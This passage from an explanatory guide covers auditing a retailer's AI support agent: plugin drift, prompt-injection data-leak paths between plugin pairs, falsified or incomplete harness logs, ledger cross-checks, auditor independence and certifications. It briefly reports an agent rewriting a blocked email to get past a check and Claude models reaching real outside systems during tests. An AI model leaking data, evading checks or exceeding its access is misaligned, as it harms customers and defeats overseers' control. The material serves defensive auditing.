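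The comparison can miss changes, because a tool can behave differently while its definition stays the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of DBHub, a database plugin. Version 0.22.2 accepted a call that could change a database even in read-only mode, but version 0.22.6 refused the same call. The retailer could detect a change like this in the tracking plugin from the hashes, but it can't get hashes for the translation plugin's code.

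For a remote plugin, the auditor can repeat a fixed set of calls and compare the results, although this can also miss changes. *ProbeID* (2026) replayed calls over 77 days and found seven tools that had drifted without a change in version number. A check using up to 32 calls per tool would have rejected only three of them. The safer approach is to send the translation plugin nothing that would do serious harm if its developer kept it.

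### Fifteen pairs of plugins

Two plugins can each pass review and still be dangerous together. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, receives text from people it shouldn't trust, and can send information out. Someone who controls that text may be able to make the agent read the private data and send it out. In a March post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) point out that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on all the tools in a session, not on any one server.

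The retailer's six plugins make 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 pairs. The ticket queue, customer database and payments plugins can read customers' data. The email, parcel tracking and translation plugins can send information out. A pair with one plugin from each group could leak data, and 3 × 3 = 9 of the 15 pairs are of this kind.

| | Email | Parcel tracking | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ticket queue** | Another customer's message goes to a stranger | A message goes into a tracking request | Messages go to the developer |
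| **Customer database** | Order histories go to a stranger | Addresses go into a tracking request | Order histories go to the developer |
| **Payments** | Refund records go to a stranger | Refund records go into a tracking request | Refund records go to the developer |

The untrusted text is always present, because a customer writes the ticket that starts each session. The count must also include plugins that only the sub-agent uses, since the main agent could put a customer's address into the research task.

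Reviewing the plugins one at a time would miss all nine pairs, because each plugin does only what it was designed to do. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 servers and found that 370 (27.2%) had at least one tool that could be used in this kind of attack. Only two servers had all the necessary capabilities on their own.

Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical. If each of the six plugins offered four tools, there would be 24 tools and 276 pairs. Labelling each tool for the three capabilities is easier, since it takes 72 labels and software can then find the risky combinations. The auditor should assign the labels, because a plugin's developer may have mislabelled its tools.

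An ordinary permission check covers one call and one credential, which helps explain why Surapani and colleagues found so little protection against risky combinations. To limit a combination, the system also has to track where the information in the call came from, even if the model paraphrased it several steps earlier.

One proposed rule blocks outgoing messages, or requires approval for them, once a session has included both private data and untrusted text. This could work for an agent that seldom handles both. At the retailer, almost every session would meet the condition as soon as the agent read the ticket and looked up the order, so staff would have to approve nearly every email.

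The retailer could instead have its gateway restrict what each of the three outgoing plugins receives. The tracking plugin would get only a parcel number from the current ticket. The email plugin would send only to that customer's address in the database. The harness would send the original message or courier's note directly to the translation plugin, so the model could not add anything. These rules would leave one of the nine pairs largely open, because the translation developer would still receive whatever customers wrote in their tickets. The retailer would have to accept that disclosure or run the translation software on its own server.

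To test the limits, the auditor can replace the translation service with a stand-in that records everything it receives. The auditor then puts a distinctive phrase in an invented customer's order history and submits a ticket asking for that history in Polish. The phrase should not reach the stand-in, but an ordinary message from the same customer should. As with the forbidden database writes, the auditor should also send a translation request containing the phrase directly to the gateway.

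## Logs: who writes the record and what it leaves out

Zhao lists "Every action is logged" as one of six common claims by organisations that run agents. A reader can't tell from this claim whether "action" includes refused requests and failed attempts, what each entry contains, who writes the log, or how anyone would notice a missing entry. At the retailer, the harness writes the log, so the main evidence about the agent comes from the software that runs it.

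To settle the claim, Zhao requires a log entry for every external action, with the details that determine its effect. The log and an independent record must also match in both directions, as for the March emails. Even a perfect match can't rule out an action that bypassed both records.

### What a usable log contains

*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al., April 2026) divides auditability into five dimensions, each of which can fail even when the other four are met. It also proposes an Auditability Card, a short disclosure form with one question for each dimension and a sixth about missing logs. The retailer's answers might look like this.

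| Dimension | Question on the card | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Which actions does the system record? | "All tool calls", by name only | Every write, refund and email, with the order, amount or recipient |
| Lifecycle coverage | Which phases of a run does the record cover? | Completed actions | Also refusals, retries, approvals and handovers to the sub-agent |
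| Policy checkability | Which policies can software check from the record? | "The refund policy" | The approval rule and the $200 limit, but not whether a message identifies someone |
| Responsibility attribution | What chain of responsibility is available? | The program that made the call | The ticket, both agents, the plugin and the approver |
| Evidence integrity | What protects the record from changes? | "Only engineers can edit it" | Signed entries, with a recent hash held by an outside firm |
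| None (a stress test) | What happens when logs are missing? | "That has never happened" | The payment service and the email gateway have their own records |

The dimensions come with measures. In the earlier example of refunds logged without their amounts, action coverage is 100%. Record fidelity is the share of required details that an auditor can recover. If the refund policy depends on the order number, amount, card and approval, record fidelity is 75%. Nian and colleagues leave the pass marks to be set for each deployment.

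Lifecycle coverage is easier to overlook. In one of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell an ordinary run from an attempt to get round the check. A missing approval entry could mean that no one gave approval or that the harness failed to record it.

Nian and colleagues made the measurements in their paper with their own tools. Their scanner reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects and rated 44% of them critical. In 64% of the findings, an agent's tool accepted unchecked input from the model. They argue that such systems are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but the scan didn't measure logging.

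Their test of Aegis is more useful to the retailer. Aegis checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed record of the decision. These steps added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, or about 50 seconds over the retailer's 6,000 monthly writes. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate it would flag about 72 of the retailer's legitimate writes each month, and dealing with those would take far more time than the delay.

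Nian and colleagues also tested hiding a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, so that some information can be recovered if logs are lost. In controlled tests with four to six agents, this method attributed 82–87% of the text to the correct agent. It can't establish whether an action complied with a policy, so it doesn't replace a log.

### Sixteen frameworks, each with one writer

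In *Hearsay* (September 2026, since revised), Dai, Yang and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They looked for a record of each run that someone who wasn't present could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None of the frameworks kept one. Three kept a log that the framework can only add entries to, but the framework itself writes it. The other thirteen had no such log.

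A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A second model, from another company, agreed on fifteen frameworks and gave the sixteenth partial credit. People rechecked only other parts of the audit, where they agreed with the first model on 26 of 33 verdicts, so the main finding depends on the two models' reading. The finding also applies only to the frameworks as published, and a company can add an outside record to any of them.

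### Why a hash chain verified on 28 false records

A hash chain, as explained earlier, ties each log entry to the one before it. If eₙ is the nth entry and H is the hash function, the harness stores with each entry the value

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

A later change to the third entry therefore changes h₃ and every value after it.

In the experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made the harness falsify entries as it wrote them. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified on all 28 records because the harness computed each hash from whatever it had written.

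The retailer's log could fail in the same way. If the harness pays $48 but logs $18, it computes the hash from "$18" and the check passes. If it never logs the payment, it chains the next entry to the last logged one, and the check still passes. Signatures have the same limit, since they show which key signed an entry but not whether the entry is true. Zhao's proof about complete and untampered logs, described earlier, covers the general case of the missing payment.

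Nian and colleagues grade log integrity from 0 for no protection to 3 for signed logs, with append-only and hash-chained logs in between. A harness that writes false entries and signs them would still score 3, so an auditor should use the scale only to judge how well a log is protected against later changes.

Records are also sometimes misleading when no one has falsified them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. In one run, the model sent three calls in a single reply. SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, which it then sent. The saved record omitted both the rejected reply and the rejection, with no sign that anything was missing.

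In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the unmodified SWE-agent saved records that lacked tool calls the model had made. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records (9%) would have misled a reader, and nearly all of them came from SWE-agent. An auditor would want to know about a refused call even if it did no harm at the time. If the retailer's model first requested a refund of $480 and then one of $48, the record should show both requests.

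### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

Dai and colleagues had the five harnesses run fourteen small coding tasks. Eight of the tasks recreated failures from real production systems, and six came from a public set of software bugs. Three language models and a group of volunteers then read the records to work out what the agent did, what fault it was trying to fix, and whether anyone had altered the record.

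For the last question, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. They first refined the changes until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not identify the altered one more often than chance.

With the records, the three models named the fault in 74–91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. The models were much worse at spotting alterations.

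| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered records called altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 44 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 43 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 29 points |
| Volunteers (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 27 points |

Gemini detected the most altered records, but only by also rejecting two in five genuine ones. Claude was the most reliable overall, but it still missed half of the altered records.

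The models were also bad at identifying where their evidence came from. They had to quote the passages they relied on, and a fixed rule identified who had written each one. The models classified their evidence as going beyond the agent's own words 18 to 55 percentage points more often than the rule did. A model reviewing the retailer's log might similarly attribute "the courier confirmed the damage" to the courier, when the line comes from the agent's summary.

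When the researchers asked Claude whether aider's falsified records were faithful, it flagged all 14 invented sentences. When they asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. The same question about faithfulness did little to reveal omissions. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but it also called 5 of 13 faithful records unfaithful.

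### Comparing two records

*Hearsay* proposes that a program outside the harness keep a second record, a ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every process the agent starts and every file it changes. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's own record. It reports items found only in the ledger as omissions, and items found only in the harness's record as fabrications or rewritten entries.

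Comparing totals isn't enough, because missing and extra entries can cancel out. Suppose the retailer's payment service and harness each list 380 refunds for November. The payment service has a refund on ticket 5120 that the harness never logged, and the harness logged one on ticket 5210 that was never paid.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on several sets of records.

| Records | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
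|---|---|---|
| aider, writing falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The rules exempt text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message. In the DeepSeek test, the researchers wrote some of these exemptions after reading the records. Without these later exemptions, the software would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean records instead of one. The GPT-5.5 results are more convincing because the researchers fixed every rule before the runs began.

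The zero in that test refers to the check for fabrications and rewrites. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the 84 records, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from them. The rules were also strict enough to detect mismatches. When the researchers compared clean records with the ledger from a different run, the software flagged all 199.

Even so, 84 records leave some uncertainty. If they were independent, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would run from zero to about 4.3%, or up to 17 false alarms a month on 400 refund requests.

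The researchers also tried to defeat the method by giving a model the rules and the ledger and asking it to add entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the software checked only that the sentence appeared in the ledger. They then allowed each ledger item to match only one entry. This stopped all 50 attempts in the next round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. The retailer needs the same rule, because otherwise its harness could log one real refund twice and still pass the comparison.

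A harness might also give the model the same false information that it puts in the log. In 14 runs, the researchers' software changed test results before they reached the model or the record, so the ledger's copy of the messages was false too. The ledger of processes still had the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For the retailer, a copy of the model's messages would therefore be weaker evidence of a refund than the payment service's own record.

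The method assumes that the harness can't write to the ledger or reach the model by another route, and the researchers enforced both conditions in the GPT-5.5 runs. It also assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. To check this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly.

These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, in a test environment run by one team. The retailer's agent handles many tickets at once and uses outside services that may time out or retry a payment, so matching its records would be harder. The ledger also had only the exit code for the last tool result of each run, because that result never goes back to the model. The one rewrite missed in the GPT-5.5 test was in one of these results.

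### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logs and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of high-risk fields. An agent that handles kettle refunds probably falls outside these fields, but one that screens the retailer's job applicants could well be covered.

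The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates in July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those tied to products covered by Annex I. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the change. Most systems on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

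Four articles matter most to an auditor.

| Article | Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Who writes the log, and how anyone checks that it is complete |
| 14 | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use | What would show that reviewers catch mistakes |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Logs that someone else controls |
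| 26 | Organisations using the system must assign competent overseers, monitor it, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Which log entries would show that the oversight took place |

*Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks, detecting substantial modifications and monitoring the system. It sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. It doesn't require the logs to have a second writer.

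The oversight duty in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* concerns the system's design, including its interface. Zhao notes that overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A log of approvals doesn't show whether they can do either. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to have the necessary training, authority and support. It also makes log retention subject to data protection law, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* does the same for logs that providers must keep.

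Standards may fill some of these gaps, but in September 2026 the international and European standards on AI logging were still drafts. A retention policy alone is weak evidence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that mid-sized companies often can't prove that their policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. An auditor can test this by asking for a specific entry from five months ago.

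### A passing answer for the support agent

The retailer could answer, "The harness logs every request, including refused ones. The payment service, the database gateway and the email gateway keep their own records, which the agent's engineers can't edit. Every night the finance team's software compares these records with the harness's log in both directions, and a named person investigates the differences. We keep the records for six months."

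Zhao advises keeping only the fields needed to reach a verdict, and limiting who can access them and how long they are kept. For the retailer, those fields might be the following.

| Second writer | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Time, ticket, order, amount, card reference and approval number | The customer's name and complaint |
| Database gateway | Time, agent, ticket, order, requested status or hash of the new address, and whether it allowed the change | The full address |
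| Email gateway | Time, ticket, sending program, and hashes of the recipient and message | The text of the email |

The hashes should use a secret key that the agent's engineers don't have. Without one, anybody with a list of customers' email addresses could hash each address and look for a match.

To test the comparison, the auditor takes a copy of one month's harness log, deletes ten entries, changes ten amounts and adds ten refunds that never happened. The software should report all 30. On a test system, the auditor also pays a refund without going through the harness, and the software should report this as an omission. An untouched copy of a log known to be complete should produce no alarms.

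Storing the logs costs little, since six months of database writes and refunds comes to about 38,400 entries, or 38 megabytes at one kilobyte each, plus the emails. Six months matches the Act's minimum, but some entries need to be kept longer. If a note about a faulty kettle stays in memory until the warranty ends, the entry showing who supplied it should be kept until then too.

The bigger drawback is the loss of privacy. Even without names, these records link a customer's orders, refunds and emails, and they remain after staff have deleted the agent's notes about her. The retailer should therefore include these records in its list of places that hold customer data, restrict who can search them, and delete them on schedule. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between detailed records and data minimisation but don't resolve it.

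A full ledger of the model's messages would be more intrusive. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger took up 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, so a similar ledger at the retailer would roughly double the stored text of tickets, notes and replies. The three narrower records would still reveal a missing or altered refund, but not a request that the harness refused and failed to log. To detect such gaps without storing the text twice, the retailer could keep keyed hashes of the model's replies. This would work only if the harness logs replies word for word. Dai and colleagues tested a ledger with the full text, so the retailer would have to test the hashes itself.

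## Who does the audit, and what a certificate shows

Suppose four auditors check the retailer's November refunds, and each concludes that every payment had a valid approval. One is an engineer on the team that runs the agent, one works in the retailer's internal audit department, one comes from an outside firm the retailer hired, and one works for an insurer that covers the retailer's losses. A reader has different reasons to doubt each auditor's conclusion.

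The engineer wants the agent to stay live and will tend to look for problems he has already guarded against. The internal auditor is checking someone else's work, but she and the engineer may answer to the same executive, who can delay or soften her report. The outside firm doesn't answer to that executive, but it wants the retailer to hire it again next year. The insurer's auditor has the least to lose by reporting a failure, because the insurer pays her and will bear some of the cost if she misses one.

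The engineer is less independent than the insurer's auditor, but he may know about a forgotten script that bypasses the gateway, which the auditor might never find. It makes sense to use his knowledge when planning the audit and leave the verdict to someone else. Independence matters less when a check is easy to repeat. Anyone with the lists of payments and approvals can match them again, but assessing a claim like "the team leaders review refunds carefully" depends largely on the auditor's judgement.

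### Who pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence on this comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where some factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat a random sample of the readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

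Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. The auditors' readings tended to be just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory and went to a regulator, whereas a software company often buys an audit to reassure its customers. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to audits of agents, but the conflict of interest does, because an auditor whose next contract depends on the client has the same reason to be lenient.

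Repeating a sample of the checks is probably the easiest part to copy. The retailer's insurer could pick 20 of the outside firm's refund checks at random and have someone else redo them.

### Three grades, and the lowest one counts

Ghanem and Al-Bander treat who controls the auditor as only one part of independence. If the auditor uses an AI model, that model may have the same blind spots as the agent. Even a fully independent auditor can reach the wrong verdict if someone has altered the records. Their September 2026 protocol therefore gives each audit three grades.

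| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do auditor and agent share? | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or the provider, but not the agent |
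| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody after the record is signed and an outsider holds proof of it, but the provider could have invented it beforehand |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI component, and the auditor gets the data independently | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produced the record |

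The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. A regulator's auditor who uses the agent's own model to check the agent's account of its work would therefore get 0.

For November's refunds, the retailer might hire an outside firm (2) that gets the data directly from the payment service and matches payments to approvals with an ordinary program (3). If the retailer's staff could edit those records unnoticed, the evidence and the audit would both score 1. Signing the records and giving an outside company a recent hash would raise the audit to 2. The audit would reach 3 only if someone other than the retailer appointed and paid the firm, and the payment service had hardware that can prove which program wrote the records.

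If an auditor or the audited company won't disclose which components it uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1.

The grades don't measure whether a record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company whose tool stopped reading web pages at 8,388,608 bytes. It returned exactly that many bytes for 74 addresses, so those pages may have been longer. As with an incomplete log, checks for tampering would not reveal any missing text. The protocol therefore requires auditors to state separately whether each observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out.

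### When auditor and agent miss the same faults

Suppose an agent and an auditing agent each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ. The probability that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose 1,000 customers make false refund claims, and the support agent and the auditing agent each miss 10% of such claims. If their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), the auditing agent catches 90 of the 100 claims that the support agent misses. If ρ = 0.5, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so both agents miss 55 claims and the auditing agent catches the other 45. If ρ = 1, the auditing agent catches none of the 100, although it would still catch 90% of false claims when tested alone.

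Adding auditing agents helps less than their number suggests. If every pair has correlation ρ, n agents are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, this stays below two, however many agents the retailer runs. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. Those judges were grading text, so the figure may differ for audits.

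A person who repeats a check by hand shares no AI components with the agent but may still find the same cases difficult. An ordinary program can also make the same mistake as the agent if the person who wrote the program and configured the agent misunderstood the refund policy.

### Where 5.9% and 90% come from

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the model to an invented agent that matches invoices to purchase orders. In one of their fault cases, the agent misses a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. They compare two audits of this case.

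In the internal audit, the company's audit team uses a second agent from the same model family, with the same connectors, and relies on logs that the provider controls. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of those misses have a shared cause, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches. Of every 100 duplicates that the first agent misses, the second would miss 90 for the same reason and catch about 9.9 of the other ten. The team would then include about 5.9 of the 100 in its audit report.

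In the external audit, an outside firm works from signed records produced on secure hardware. It uses another vendor's model and a fixed program that compares invoices, orders and receipts. Assuming the program catches every duplicate and the firm reports 90% of those, the firm would report 90% of all duplicates.

These figures come from a model with declared parameters, not from measurements in a real audit. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the two main assumptions behind the internal audit's 5.9%, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model leaves out false alarms. It also leaves out anything the human team finds for itself, so an internal auditor who compared the invoices could do much better.

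Changing the auditor's tools matters more in this model than changing who employs the auditor. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family would surface 8.9% of the duplicates, even with tamper-evident records, while an internal team with the external firm's tools and records would surface 60%. But the assumption that outside firms report 90% of what they find looks generous compared with Gujarat, where auditors reported violations at 7% of plants when 59% had them. If outside firms reported faults at that rate, roughly one in eight, the external audit would surface about 12% of the duplicates instead of 90%. The retailer therefore has good reason to ask who pays the auditor as well as which tools the auditor uses.

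### Problems with taking the lowest grade

The argument for using the minimum instead of an average is that someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to defeat only one of the three protections, and an average would hide that weakness. For example, someone who controls the auditor can get anything signed, and someone who can alter the records can make them support any story.

Ghanem and Al-Bander have several reservations about their own rule. The three scales are separate rankings, so a 2 for control of the auditor need not give as much protection as a 2 for evidence. Splitting one level into two could also change an audit's overall grade, even if the audit itself stayed the same.

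Audits with the same grade can also differ widely. In the model, audits with an overall grade of 1 surface between 0% and 51.6% of the type of fault they handle worst. The internal team with the external firm's tools is at the top of that range. It does better than an audit with 2 on all three scales, the suggested minimum for high-risk systems, which surfaces 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore treat their minimum grades as placeholders.

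The minimum isn't clearly the best way to combine the grades, either. It ranked the audits by their worst result about as well as averaging the three grades did, and slightly less well than multiplying them. Of the 64 possible combinations, the minimum overstated the model's assurance in 17, the average in 59 and the product in 10, but the product understated it more often. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the minimum partly because it is easy to read and points to the weakest grade. They require auditors to publish all three grades, and the retailer should ask for all three.

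### AIUC-1, a certificate for one agent

A buyer can seldom audit every vendor, so a market for certificates has developed. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a private certification standard for agents, in 2025. AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* and the text of the standard's July 2026 release to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The release has 51 active requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

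The evidence includes policies, system settings, logs and test results. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The auditor would check the agent's transaction limits, its record of tool calls and the settings that restrict its tools. A tester would also try to make it take unauthorised actions and reach restricted data. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, says that auditors also review production code and that each agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts.

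Outside experts must test tool calls, harmful outputs and invented answers at least every three months. The full audit takes place once a year.

Each requirement in the standard has core controls and supplemental ones. For tool calls, the core controls are checks before execution, transaction caps and logging. Human approval of sensitive actions is supplemental, so an agent could be certified even if nobody approves its refunds. Monitoring for changed plugin definitions and preventing a sub-agent from inheriting its parent's permissions are also supplemental. Neither memory between sessions nor restoring a backup appears in any of the 51 requirement summaries.

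AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the auditor's work. According to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first accredited audit firm, AIUC also looks for gaps at the start and helps the vendor fix them. AIUC therefore both advises vendors and tests the result, while Schellman describes itself as an assessor only. The whole process typically takes four to eight weeks.

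Zeltser, a security executive, is also concerned in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor chooses the auditor and decides which agent to certify, and that AIUC sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which charged the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

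AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is reasonable, but how strong the incentive is depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. In its submission, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create false confidence.

*AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company has raised $40 million. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced a joint certification with the AICPA, the US accountants' association. Neither fact shows that certified agents cause less harm. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for control of the auditor, a firm that the vendor chooses and pays scores 2.

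### ISO/IEC 42001, a certificate for a management system

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI in an organisation. PECB, which certifies auditors, says it specifies requirements for setting up, running and continually improving an AI management system. A vendor can meet these requirements by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and correcting problems across the company. An auditor may examine individual agents, but the certificate covers the system for managing them.

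| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An identified agent system | An organisation's management of AI |
| Main evidence | Controls on the agent and repeated technical tests | Policies, processes and records of how staff follow them |
| Who accredits the auditors | AIUC | Separate accreditation bodies |
| Duration | One year, with tests at least every three months | Three years, with a smaller audit each year |
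| What a buyer still needs to find out | Whether its own setup matches the one tested | Whether the agent it wants is well controlled |

The three-year cycle is from *ISO 42001 recertification* by Sprinto, a company that sells compliance software. Sprinto also says that auditors follow about 10 to 20 AI systems from end to end at renewal. A large vendor may have many more, so auditors may not follow the agent the retailer wants.

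A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that award these certificates. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the standard covers the bodies' impartiality, but not whether they share components with the audited system or who could have altered the evidence.

The two certificates complement each other, but they may not be independent opinions. Schellman certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001 and audits them for AIUC-1, so a vendor can hire one firm for both. This saves time, but a weakness in that firm's work could affect both certificates.

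### What to check in a certificate

Suppose the retailer considers replacing its support agent with a vendor's product that has an AIUC-1 certificate. It should ask for the audit report and check the following:

- Which agent, model versions, tools and data flows did the auditor examine? "The vendor's support agent" is too vague if the retailer will connect it to a different payment service.
- Which release of the standard applied, and which optional requirements and supplemental controls did the audit include? The retailer would want human approval of sensitive actions on that list.
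- Who chose and paid the auditor, who ran the tests, and who helped the vendor prepare? If an auditing agent did some of the work, which model did it use?
- What did the latest quarterly test find? Zeltser points out that the certificate itself reflects only the annual audit.
- Which problems remain open, and did the auditor attach any conditions? A report should also show which faults the vendor fixed and whether anyone tested the fixes.
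- What has changed since the audit? AIUC lists new models, instructions, tools, permissions and memory settings among the changes that should prompt a reassessment of the affected controls.

Even good answers to all of these questions cover only the vendor's setup. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured and controlled the product properly. The retailer might give the agent a credential that can delete backups, or connect a translation plugin that the auditor never saw.

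The retailer can still reuse much of the vendor's evidence. If the report shows that testers failed to get a payment above the agent's limit, the retailer only needs to confirm that the same limit works with its own payment service. But it has to run the memory marker test, the backup restoration and the planted refund requests itself, because they depend on its data, systems and staff.

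## What a questionnaire cannot establish

An organisation can give a satisfactory answer to every question and still have an agent that causes harm. The person answering may not know the truth, or may leave part of it out. The questions may not cover the fault, and the system may change after the answer. An agent may also behave badly within good controls. Checking the answers against records catches many false ones, but it does little to reveal faults that the questions don't cover, and it can't show how a model will behave in the future.

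### Answers given in good faith

An honest answer to a questionnaire can be wrong. Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests, built by an outside partner, in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the environment online, and in four cases Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner caused the mistake, so either company might have answered "yes" in good faith if asked whether the test environment was cut off from the internet.

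Searching the records didn't find every incident at first either. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access, and these contained the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed them only in August, because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A direct question probably wouldn't have led to the discovery. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity.

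Such gaps can go unnoticed for months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, mentions a gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse that lasted eleven months without Anthropic noticing. An engineer at the retailer might say that the approval rule covers every payment, basing her answer on how the rule worked when she wrote it.

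A form that offers only "yes" and "no" makes this worse, because people who aren't sure will tend to choose "yes". The auditor should allow "not known" as an answer and ask who could find out.

### Answers that leave something out

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means models acting on aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic published a redacted version of the report and gave METR the internal one, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident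 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that appeared only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have good reasons to withhold such examples, since they could help someone evade the monitoring. But without them, a reader could rate the monitoring too highly even if every sentence in the public version was true.

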